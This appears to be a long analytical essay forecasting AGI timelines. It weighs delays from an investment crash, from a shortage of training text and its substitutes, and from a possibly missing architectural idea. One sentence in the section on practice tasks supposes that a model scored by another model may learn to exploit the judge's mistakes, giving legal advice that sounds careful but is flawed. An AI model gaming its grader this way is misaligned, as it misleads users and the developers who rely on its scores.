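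Compute is now scarce, and AI companies pay a premium for it. That makes a 50% fall in investment less likely today, but doesn't rule it out. Companies ordering data centers in 2026 assume several more years of rapid growth, but demand could level off just as those data centers open.

### A crash as evidence about AI

A crash could also make forecasters doubt that AGI is near, even if it did little to slow the research. Forecasters can easily count the same delay twice. Suppose a new model disappoints customers, revenue stalls and investors leave. The model's flaws would have delayed AGI even if the company had unlimited money. Only the further delay from buying fewer chips comes from lower investment.

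Something like the start of this sequence has happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links weak sales to the company's newest model. Anthropic was growing quickly just before that, so OpenAI's trouble is better evidence about its own products than about AI in general.

The cause of the crash should affect how far forecasters change their dates. If interest rates rose sharply or a war disrupted oil supplies, AI shares could fall by half for reasons unrelated to the technology. Improvements in the technology could even ruin investors by leading to a price war. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, even though its customers were using more AI. Years of falling use across all the main companies would be a much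 stronger reason to expect a delay, especially if customers said the systems didn't save them any work.

Forecasters have more direct evidence of AI progress than share prices. They can measure time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) and test whether new models are better at predicting text. Share prices depend on investors' beliefs about competition, interest rates and who will keep the profits, as well as about the technology. Anyone who would move their AGI date much later because of a crash should also have moved it much earlier when share prices were rising.

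### The delay in the reference case

In a discussion of Todd's post about AI stocks, one reader argued that a crash would hurt AI much more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet, because growth in both compute and the number of researchers depends on investment. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he argued that shares can crash without investment falling much, and that by the time a spending cut reduced the supply of compute, new advances might have brought investors back. The reader partly accepted this. Todd is less confident than before that investment would survive a crash, because companies now borrow more and spend more relative to their revenue.

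Governments could replace some of the lost money. Chatham House expects that after a crash, American AI companies would seek more defense contracts, and that Chinese developers would suffer less because they have state funding as well as private investors.

Arithmetic supports the view that the effect would be modest, as long as investment recovers. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips is 100 at the start of 2027 and companies plan to expand it 2.2x a year. They would add 120 in the first year and have 1,065 after three. Now suppose spending instead falls to half the amount planned for 2027 and stays there for three years. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year, companies add 60 in the first year, 81 in the second and 109 in the third, which brings the stock to 350.

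If companies spend half of what they had planned for 2027, their spending falls by only a little under a fifth from 2026, because they had planned to spend about 1.6 times as much as in that year. That is close to the fall in information technology investment in 2001, but in this scenario spending stays low for longer.

A stock of 350 instead of 1,065 is 0.48 orders of magnitude smaller. If training compute falls short by the same factor, and effective compute normally grows 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, the delay is a little under half a year. If software progress also slows in proportion, the delay is 0.8 years. The table shows these delays, in years, for deeper or longer crashes. In every row, growth returns to its old rate after the crash.

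| Spending on chips from the start of 2027 | Stock at the end | Planned stock | Delay if software continues at 3x a year | Delay if software slows in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the 2027 plan for three years | 350 | 1,065 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Half the 2027 plan for five years | 697 | 5,154 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Nothing for three years | 100 | 1,065 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Nothing for five years | 100 | 5,154 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

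Even if nobody bought an AI chip for five years, the delay would be under three years. These figures are probably too low, because the table assumes that leading companies keep increasing their share of the world's chips, which they might not be able to afford after a crash. If training compute grew only as fast as the world's stock of chips, three years of investment at half the 2027 plan would cause a delay of 1.2 years if software progress were unaffected, or 2.1 years if it slowed in proportion.

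On that harsher assumption, AGI could be delayed by five years, but only if spending stayed at half the 2027 plan for about seven years and software progress slowed in full proportion. If software kept improving 3x a year, the delay would be 3.2 years even if spending never recovered. After 2000, by contrast, even investment in communications equipment was growing again within three years.

A fair guess is that a three-year crash in investment would delay an AGI-level system by about one year, to mid-2032. A crash in 2027 would hardly affect forecasts that put AGI near the start of 2028, because companies have already ordered most of the chips they would use by then.

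If spending stayed permanently at half the 2027 plan, and software progress depended partly on compute and slowed gradually, AGI would be delayed by about five years, to mid-2036. But investors would probably keep spending that low for so long only if AI had stopped becoming more useful, in which case the technical problem would be the main cause of the delay.

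## Running short of training data

Extra compute improves a language model only if there is useful data to train it on. Models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is growing about 3% a year while training compute grows 4x a year. If companies run out of text, more chips, power and money will improve models less than before.

### Why larger models need more text

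Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A model with more parameters can represent more patterns, but it needs more examples to learn which patterns are real. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that when the size of a model doubles, its training text should double too. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, and four times as much training text. Both used the same compute, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

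The result is usually written as a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about 0.8 English words each). E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the errors from having too small a model and too little text.

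Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's constants did not fit the original data, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and the best use of compute is estimated at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To keep that ratio, a developer with four times as much compute should double both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

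Suppose that compute keeps growing but text does not. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, would ideally use 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. The table shows the error above E as compute grows from there. The last column compares the value of each tenfold increase in compute when text is fixed with its value when text keeps up.

| Training compute | Error if text grows too | Error if text stays at 41 trillion tokens | Value of the last tenfold increase |
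| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1x | 0.047 | 0.047 | – |
| 10x | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.85 |
| 100x | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.51 |
| 1,000x | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.27 |
| 10,000x | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.13 |

A shortage of text hardly matters at first, but after that each tenfold increase in compute helps about half as much as the one before. With 41 trillion tokens, the error can never fall below 0.022, however large the model. A company with unlimited text would reach that level with about 75 times the original compute. These figures are rough, because Hoffmann's largest models had about 16 billion parameters and the calculation assumes that a model is trained on each text only once.

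### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), later updated with figures for 2024. It puts the text on all web pages in Google's index at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but models can usefully train on that portion several times. Adjusting for both gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

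The largest training sets then held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4x a year. At that rate, one training run would need the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Many companies train small models on more text than the formula gives, because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and his coauthors calculated that this practice could bring the date forward by a year.

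The leading companies no longer publish the size of their training sets, but compute allows a rough estimate. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run using the 5 × 10^27 FLOP that Colossus 2 could supply in three months would need 130 trillion tokens, a third of the stock. With compute growing 4x a year, a run would need all 400 trillion in the second half of 2028. The old median still looks about right, though the date would be later if companies spent much of their compute on other kinds of training.

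Paying people to write more would not help much. Ten million people typing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies need substitutes for human-written text, and Villalobos's group always expected them to find some.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the same text more than once, which developers already do. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over model-written text, while OLMo 3's developers limited themselves to four to seven passes.

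*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared small models trained on repeated text with small models trained on the same amount of new text, to measure how quickly repetition loses its value. In a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) supports the finding that models can make more passes over larger datasets before repetition loses its value, using theory and experiments.

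A model trained on the same text too many times starts memorizing it, and its predictions of new text get worse. Chai and Xiong estimated that with 500 million different tokens, the best run would use 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and that more compute would make the model worse. That run uses roughly 35 times as much compute as the ideal single pass over the same text. With compute growing 4x a year, repetition therefore keeps extra compute useful for about two and a half years. The 2028 date already includes most of that time, because the stock of 400 trillion tokens accounts for several passes.

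Larger models memorize more easily, so Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for repeating data to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is a constant times R × N/U, where R is the number of extra passes through the data, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of different tokens. For 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes, while a fuller version of the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When the researchers trained both models, the larger one had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one.

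Developers can also make memorization harder. Lovelace and colleagues cut the penalty by about 70% by using ten times the normal amount of weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) combined strong weight decay with ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match what this method could achieve with 200 million tokens. That figure assumes infinitely many, infinitely large models, so a real company would gain less and would still need a lot of compute. But when the researchers trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the improvement from ensembling.

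### Images and video

Estimates of how much images and video could add to the supply of training data vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues put the world's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, and did not think this was enough to prevent a shortage. In 2024, Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio might triple the available data. A year later, it put the increase at tenfold or more, enough for training sets to keep growing until 2030. There is no standard way to convert a minute of video into tokens, which probably explains much of the difference.

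It is less clear whether video teaches a model to do intellectual work. As of 2025, models were worse at answering questions about pictures than questions about text, and sometimes failed on questions that people find easy. Video should help with robotics and using a computer screen, but it seems a poor replacement for the next hundred trillion tokens of textbooks, arguments and code.

### Text written by models

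Models can write far more training text than people can, and having them rewrite existing documents seems to work best. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of ordinary and model-written text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no better than training on ordinary text, and training only on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch was clearly worse. The benefits also seemed smaller for larger models.

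*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much synthetic text reduces the need for human text, as distinct from how much it speeds up training. With 32 rewritten versions of each document, a small model did as well as if it had 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting model-written explanations between parts of each document raised this to 1.80 times. Llama 3.1 8B, which generated the synthetic text, had been trained on vastly more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so it may have passed on some outside knowledge. The researchers give reasons to think this does not explain the whole gain. Still, a leading company that has already used all the good text has no model trained on more of it to generate synthetic data.

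Training on model-written text can also make a model worse, an effect called model collapse. Suppose a model learns from a million sentences and then writes a million more for its successor. A fact that should appear once in ten million sentences will probably be missing, so the successor can't learn it. Each generation loses more of the rare cases. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) by training each generation of a small language model on the previous one's output. Performance dropped clearly when they kept none of the original training text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it.

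Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Position* and found that the most alarming results came from experiments that replaced all the real data in every generation. Companies have no reason to do this. If they add model-written text to the real data instead, errors generally stop growing, though Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare cases. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that certain kinds of models can collapse badly even if their developers keep all the real data.

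Checking the text before training on it also helps, though not always for long. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that in math reasoning experiments, a model trained repeatedly on its own best-scoring answers improved at first, then got worse if the number of answers stayed the same each round. Increasing the number each round mostly prevented the decline.

### Users and deployed agents

Conversations and private messages are another large source of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, enough to delay a shortage by about a year and a half. But much of this text is low quality, rival companies control the different platforms, and using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy.

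Records of AI agents at work are probably more valuable, because they can show what happened after the AI acted, such as whether a programmer accepted a change or a customer's problem came back. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably have to learn from experience like this to go beyond what people already know. But the results can be hard to interpret, since a user who leaves without complaining may be satisfied or may have given up. Many business customers also will not let an AI company train on their work.

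### Practice tasks that a computer can score

Reinforcement learning also avoids the shortage of text, by training the model on attempts it generates itself. A developer builds a practice environment, such as a copy of some software with a bug and tests that pass only when the bug is gone. The model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. That is roughly 100,000 tokens of practice for each token people supplied.

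Companies need a steady supply of new environments, because a model learns little from a task it always solves or never solves. Some are cheap to make. For example, a developer can remove a feature from existing software, keep the tests and ask the model to rebuild it. If an environment costs $1,000 on average (an illustrative figure), a million would cost $1 billion, very little compared with the $745 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

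Longer tasks cost more to check. If a skilled person paid $100 an hour has to complete each task once to show that it is possible, checking a week-long task costs $4,000 and a year-long one $200,000. Checking a million year-long tasks would cost $200 billion. AI could do much of this work, but only in fields where it can already recognize a good result.

Scoring attempts can cost even more than building the tasks. If a model needs 1,000 attempts at each task and an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour judging each attempt, scoring costs $100,000 per task, or $100 billion for a million tasks. A computer could run software tests for almost nothing. A company can use another model as the judge, but the model in training may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, it might write legal advice that sounds careful but wouldn't hold up in court.

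Slow feedback is a worse problem, because money can't speed it up. If the result of a decision takes six months to appear, a model could go through only nine rounds of practice between the end of 2026 and mid-2031. It could try many decisions in each round, but it would have to wait for the results before learning from them. Training on records of past decisions avoids the wait, but the records show only what happened after the choice somebody made, not what would have happened otherwise. An AGI-level system also has to master management, scientific strategy and policy, where results are often both slow to appear and hard to score.

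### Whether compute can replace data

In the AI Futures Project's model, data implicitly improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guesses that modeling data separately would push the forecast dates slightly later, at least if developers can't rely fully on synthetic data. Lovelace and colleagues go further, describing data rather than compute as today's bottleneck.

Epoch AI argues the opposite, that companies can increasingly use compute to generate the data they need. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes several techniques as competing ways to use compute once the text runs out. The table converts the measured or estimated gains into time, assuming that a company's need for text doubles each year.

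| Substitute | Equivalent increase in text | Extra years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images and video | 3x to 10x | 1.6 to 3.3 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | up to 5.2x | up to 2.4 |
| Rewritten text | 1.5x to 1.8x | 0.6 to 0.8 |

If the lowest figure for images and video, the full gain from ensembling and the lowest figure for rewriting could be multiplied, they would give 23 times as much text, enough for another four and a half years. That would postpone the shortage from 2028 to early 2033, after AGI arrives in the reference case. Even half that delay would postpone it to about the end of 2030. The weakness of this estimate is that the experiments on ensembling and rewriting used models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

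Epoch AI's side has the better argument about the total quantity of data, especially for code and mathematics. Lifland's concern is more convincing for work that nobody can score quickly, because none of these substitutes provides the missing feedback. A data shortage is therefore more likely to lengthen the time between automated AI research and AGI than to delay both equally.

### The delay in the reference case

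If a data shortage made each order of magnitude of training compute worth half as much, compute would contribute 0.30 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.60. Software improvements that reduce the compute each operation needs act like extra compute, so they would lose half their value too. Improvements that let a model learn more from each document would keep their full value, or even relieve the shortage. The table gives the delay in years for both cases, again by simple arithmetic.

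| Start of the shortage | Delay if software keeps its full value | Delay if software also loses half its value | Best guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2027 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Start of 2028 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2 |

If a data shortage begins in 2028, an AGI-level system would arrive in mid-2033 on the best guess, or in early 2035 with the longer delay. If each tenfold increase were instead worth half as much as the one before, as in the Chinchilla calculation, the delay would be 2.6 years with software at full value. None of these dates is in the late 2030s. The substitutes will probably work at least partly, so a delay of about half a year is more likely than one of two years.

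The clearest sign of a shortage would be larger training runs reducing prediction error by less than earlier results implied, even after developers had tried training on the same text more times and on rewritten versions of it. OpenAI's 2026 results are evidence against a shortage, since its models' error on unseen code began falling much faster. But code is unusually easy to generate and check, so similar measurements on law, medicine or history would be more informative. If models' scores on automatically checked tasks kept rising for a year or two while expert ratings of their research plans and business decisions barely improved, that would be strong evidence that companies were running short of the data an AGI-level system needs.

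## Whether a new architecture or learning method is needed

Language models would not run short of data if they learned as efficiently as people. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, and a law student qualifies after reading a tiny fraction of the text that a model trains on. Some researchers conclude that current systems lack something that more chips and data will not provide. If they are right, companies would still have to wait for someone to find the missing idea, even if they had enough chips, electricity and money.

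### What might be missing

Critics most often say that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A model's parameters stop changing when its developer finishes training it. During a task the model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but it loses that information when the session ends. In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, which would not teach anyone to play well however good the instructions were.

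Developers can't simply keep training a model on each day's work, because the same parameters hold its older knowledge and new training overwrites it. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this "catastrophic forgetting" in 1989, and researchers have since found ways to reduce it. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues trained a small model on new facts and then tested it on older questions. Ordinary training cut its score by 89%. Updating only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts taught the model just as much and cut the score by 11%. Facts are easier to learn than other parts of a job, though, such as which mistakes matter and when to ask for help.

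Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, puts more weight on how much data models need. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalize far worse than people, and that the field was moving from an age of scaling to a new age of research. He expected a system that learns like a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, had already defined intelligence in similar terms, as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. By this definition, a model that has practiced for every known exam could have a lot of skill but little intelligence.

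Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a model can't learn from text how the physical world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. He wants systems that predict the consequences of actions instead of the next word, and he left Meta in late 2025 to build them. The lack of physical understanding matters most for robots. Lawyers and programmers need little physical intuition, so a system could lack it and still do most intellectual work.

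These views were common among researchers in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report published that March, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question did not cover how long a new approach would take, so someone could believe that AGI needs one more invention and still expect it by 2030. The term "current approaches" is also unclear, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, only six months before the report.

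Several prominent skeptics have moved their dates earlier. Chollet said in 2025 that he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from ten years to five, because models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said in October 2025 that agents would need about a decade to become as useful as employees, partly because they couldn't learn continually. A few months later he wrote that coding agents had basically started working in December. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030.

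### How earlier limits fell

Kokotajlo, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, is skeptical of most claims about fundamental limits, because AI has been overcoming supposed limits for ten years. He finds two especially plausible, continual learning and data efficiency. He thinks there has been some progress on both, but would not be very surprised if it covered only a small part of the distance to human level. He also thinks it plausible that human level on both is only a few years away.

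Results on Chollet's own test partly support both sides. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small visual puzzles, each with a new rule to work out from a few examples. OpenAI's models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, despite four years of enormous growth in compute. Then o3, a reasoning model, scored 76% at the end of 2024. Chollet had been right that larger models of the same kind would not solve the puzzles, but researchers found a method that did before the decade was over.

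*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, describes a slow scenario in which such methods come too rarely. In that scenario, reasoning models get better at well-defined problems with right answers, but agents remain unreliable and struggle especially with tasks that take people more than a few hours. AGI has not arrived by 2035. Much of this has already turned out wrong, since agents now often complete software tasks that take people days. The part about work without clear right answers has held up better, since models do poorly on METR's judgment tasks.

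Companies might also work around these gaps. Kokotajlo suggests that a company could learn from all its deployed agents at once, which might make up for how much data each lesson takes. To replace continual learning, it could give models huge file systems to read from, update their parameters regularly and quickly build new practice environments. He thinks this could be enough to automate most AI research. It seems less likely to be enough for every other profession, because an agent at a hospital, for example, would need to learn that hospital's practices, and the hospital may not allow an AI company to train on its records.

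### Learning new games

Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, designed the third version, ARC-AGI-3, to measure learning from experience. The test puts a system into small video games without instructions. The system has to find out by trial what the controls do and how to win, and its score depends partly on how few moves it needs compared with people. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

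Models then improved very quickly. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports scores of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out around the start of September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

Even the lower scores are strong evidence that models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar system from their own experience, at least for an hour or so. Many skeptics thought scaling would never produce this ability. The 30-point difference between setups suggests that some of this ability comes from the software around the model. The games are also much easier to learn from than a job, because they respond immediately to every move and a model doesn't have to retain anything from one session to the next.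 A company could also have trained its models on thousands of similar games, which would make a high score weaker evidence of general learning ability.

An older comparison by Epoch AI is a reason for caution about data efficiency. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI ability around the time reasoning models arrived, but continued at its old rate on the fourth, which is based on a coding test called WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Progress has perhaps been slower when a model can't make many attempts, as is usual in a real job.

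### OpenAI's pretraining record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist makes a different case for the existing approach (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of what AI can do comes from training ever better predictors, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. The paper includes OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures its base models' error in predicting new text.

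Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the measure, log-perplexity. Given the words "I really like", a model assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities across all the words in the test text, and a lower number is better. The last column of the table converts OpenAI's figures back into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

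| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

These differences are more significant than they look, because once the easy words are predictable, each extra point of accuracy is harder to get than the last. At the rate METR measured after February 2026, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months. METR estimates a sevenfold speedup since then, but the figure ranges from fourfold to tenfold depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

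The record of base models' loss on OpenAI's code makes it very hard to argue that pretraining has hit a wall, but it is weaker evidence about whether AGI needs a new architecture or learning method. A base model's parameters are fixed when OpenAI tests it, so its loss doesn't measure learning on the job. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that or the amount of training data, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether models are learning more from each document. The test text is also OpenAI's own code, so a company that put more code in its training mix would probably get a lower loss on this test without improving as much at anything else.

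The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's acceleration is a measurement artifact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact, and the token change came two years too early to explain it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

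The slow progress in pretraining may be more informative than the rapid gains in overall capability. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining was little better than GPT-4's, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. According to Epoch AI's figures, the best score on its index rose by 11 or 12 points in the eleven months after o3's release. At that pace, a gain of 22 points, the difference between the two models, would take more than a year and a half.

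Other evidence also indicates that loss misses much of the improvement in models' capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models with almost no change in loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). A new training method therefore sustained progress while pretraining stalled. This counts against the idea that scaling alone is enough, but also against a long delay in reaching AGI.

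### The wait for an idea

Researchers look for new methods while companies add compute, so a missing idea delays AGI only if nobody has found it by the time everything else is ready. In the reference case, everything else is ready T = 5.56 years after the end of 2025. Researchers find the idea at a rate r, where a rate of 10% a year means an average wait of ten years.

If the rate is constant, the chance that the idea is still missing after t years is e^(−rt). The expected delay is the chance that it is still missing at time T, multiplied by the average further wait, 1/r:

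expected delay = e^(−rT) / r

At a discovery rate of 10% a year, there is a 57% chance that the idea is still missing in mid-2031. If it is, the average wait from then is ten years, so the expected delay is 5.7 years. At 30% a year, the chance falls to 19% and the wait to 3.3 years, which gives an expected delay of 0.6 years. Tripling the rate cuts the expected delay to about a ninth because it makes a delay both less likely and shorter.

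AGI might need two ideas, with the second out of reach until somebody finds the first. For example, researchers might not discover what prevents a model from learning good judgment until they have built one that learns continually. If both ideas have the same rate,

expected delay = e^(−rT) × (2/r + T)

The table shows the results of both formulas for the reference case. The delays (in years) and percentages come from simple arithmetic, not from any published forecast.

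| Rate per year | Chance that one missing idea causes no delay | Expected delay from one idea | Chance that one idea delays AGI to 2037 or later | Expected delay from two ideas in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 24% | 15.1 | 58% | 34.5 |
| 10% | 43% | 5.7 | 33% | 14.7 |
| 20% | 67% | 1.6 | 11% | 5.1 |
| 30% | 81% | 0.6 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 94% | 0.1 | under 1% | 0.6 |

If researchers could look for both ideas at once, the expected delay would be 9.8 years at a rate of 10% and 1.2 years at 30%.

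Comparing these averages with median forecasts is misleading because a small chance of waiting for decades raises the average a lot. At 10% a year, the expected delay is 5.7 years, but the median arrival date moves only 1.4 years, from mid-2031 to the end of 2032. At 20% or more, the median does not move.

Companies also need time to turn an idea into a product. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. If putting a new method to full use takes two years, the expected delay from one idea rises to 7.0 years at a rate of 10% and to 1.1 years at 30%.

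Early AGI forecasts are less exposed than later ones to a shortage of chips or electricity, and more exposed to a missing idea. Someone who expects AGI near the start of 2028 can mostly ignore a chip shortage in 2029. But if AGI needs an idea that nobody has found by December 2026, researchers have little more than a year to find it in time. If the rate of discovery is constant, the expected delay past the start of 2028 is 9.0 years at 10% a year and 2.4 years at 30%.

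### How often new ideas arrive

The rate of breakthroughs is very hard to estimate because there are few past cases. If only the transformer and reasoning models count, the ten years from 2017 to 2026 had two breakthroughs, or 20% a year. Adding large-scale pretraining and training on human feedback would make it 40%. But a count that begins with a breakthrough is bound to look high. Starting in 2018 leaves only one of the first two, in nine years, or 11% a year. *What Indicators Should We Watch* estimates that breakthroughs on this scale come every few years, and that AGI within three or four years would need about one a year.

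Even if everyone agreed on what to count, two events would be too few for a good estimate. If breakthroughs arrive at random, two in ten years is consistent with any rate from about 4% to 63% a year (a 90% interval). In the reference case, the expected delay is 23 years at the lowest rate and less than three weeks at the highest. The uncertainty about chips, power or money is far smaller, because physical capacity grows in ways that people can measure and plan.

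It also matters whether researchers need a particular breakthrough or whether any would do. Reasoning models were a great advance, but they did not give models a lasting memory. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for 37 years without solving it. If each year counts as one failed try, Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2), gives under 3% for the next year. But very few people worked on the problem for most of that time. If research effort grew 30% a year (an illustrative figure), all the work since 1989 amounts to about four years at today's level, and the rule gives 17%.

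The skeptics' own forecasts suggest similar rates. Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years corresponds to a rate of 5% to 20% a year. LeCun said in January 2025 that a new kind of AI would replace language models within three to five years, which corresponds to 20% to 33% a year.

A new idea that advances AI could be about data rather than architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and changes to the models and training methods added a factor of 3.7, or only about 1.2x a year. The experiment starts after the transformer and stops at 10^19 FLOP, so it could miss an invention that helps mainly at large scale. Still, AI has improved greatly since 2019 without a new architecture as important as the transformer.

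The missing idea may already be published. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, The Information reported that it was a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times to do more computation without storing more parameters. Researchers had published a version of this in 2018. Pachocki replied that current models, including Astra, perform no more than twice as many sequential steps as GPT-4, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. So even if the report is correct, the change is modest. But it would still mean that a company scaled up an idea eight years after it was published, which is a reason to expect some of the next breakthroughs to come from old papers.

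Forecasters can also easily count one breakthrough twice. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI that helps with research, but nostalgebraist suspects it was the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. If so, the fast progress of 2026 partly reflects an invention from 2024 and is weaker evidence of how soon the next one will come.

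### The delay in the reference case

An AGI-level system may not need a new architecture or learning method. The reference case already includes software progress of 3x a year, some of which came from past inventions, so an ability should count as missing only if ordinary progress would not supply it. ARC-AGI-3 makes the need for a new method less likely than it seemed in 2025, but poor results on judgment tasks keep it plausible, so even odds seem fair.

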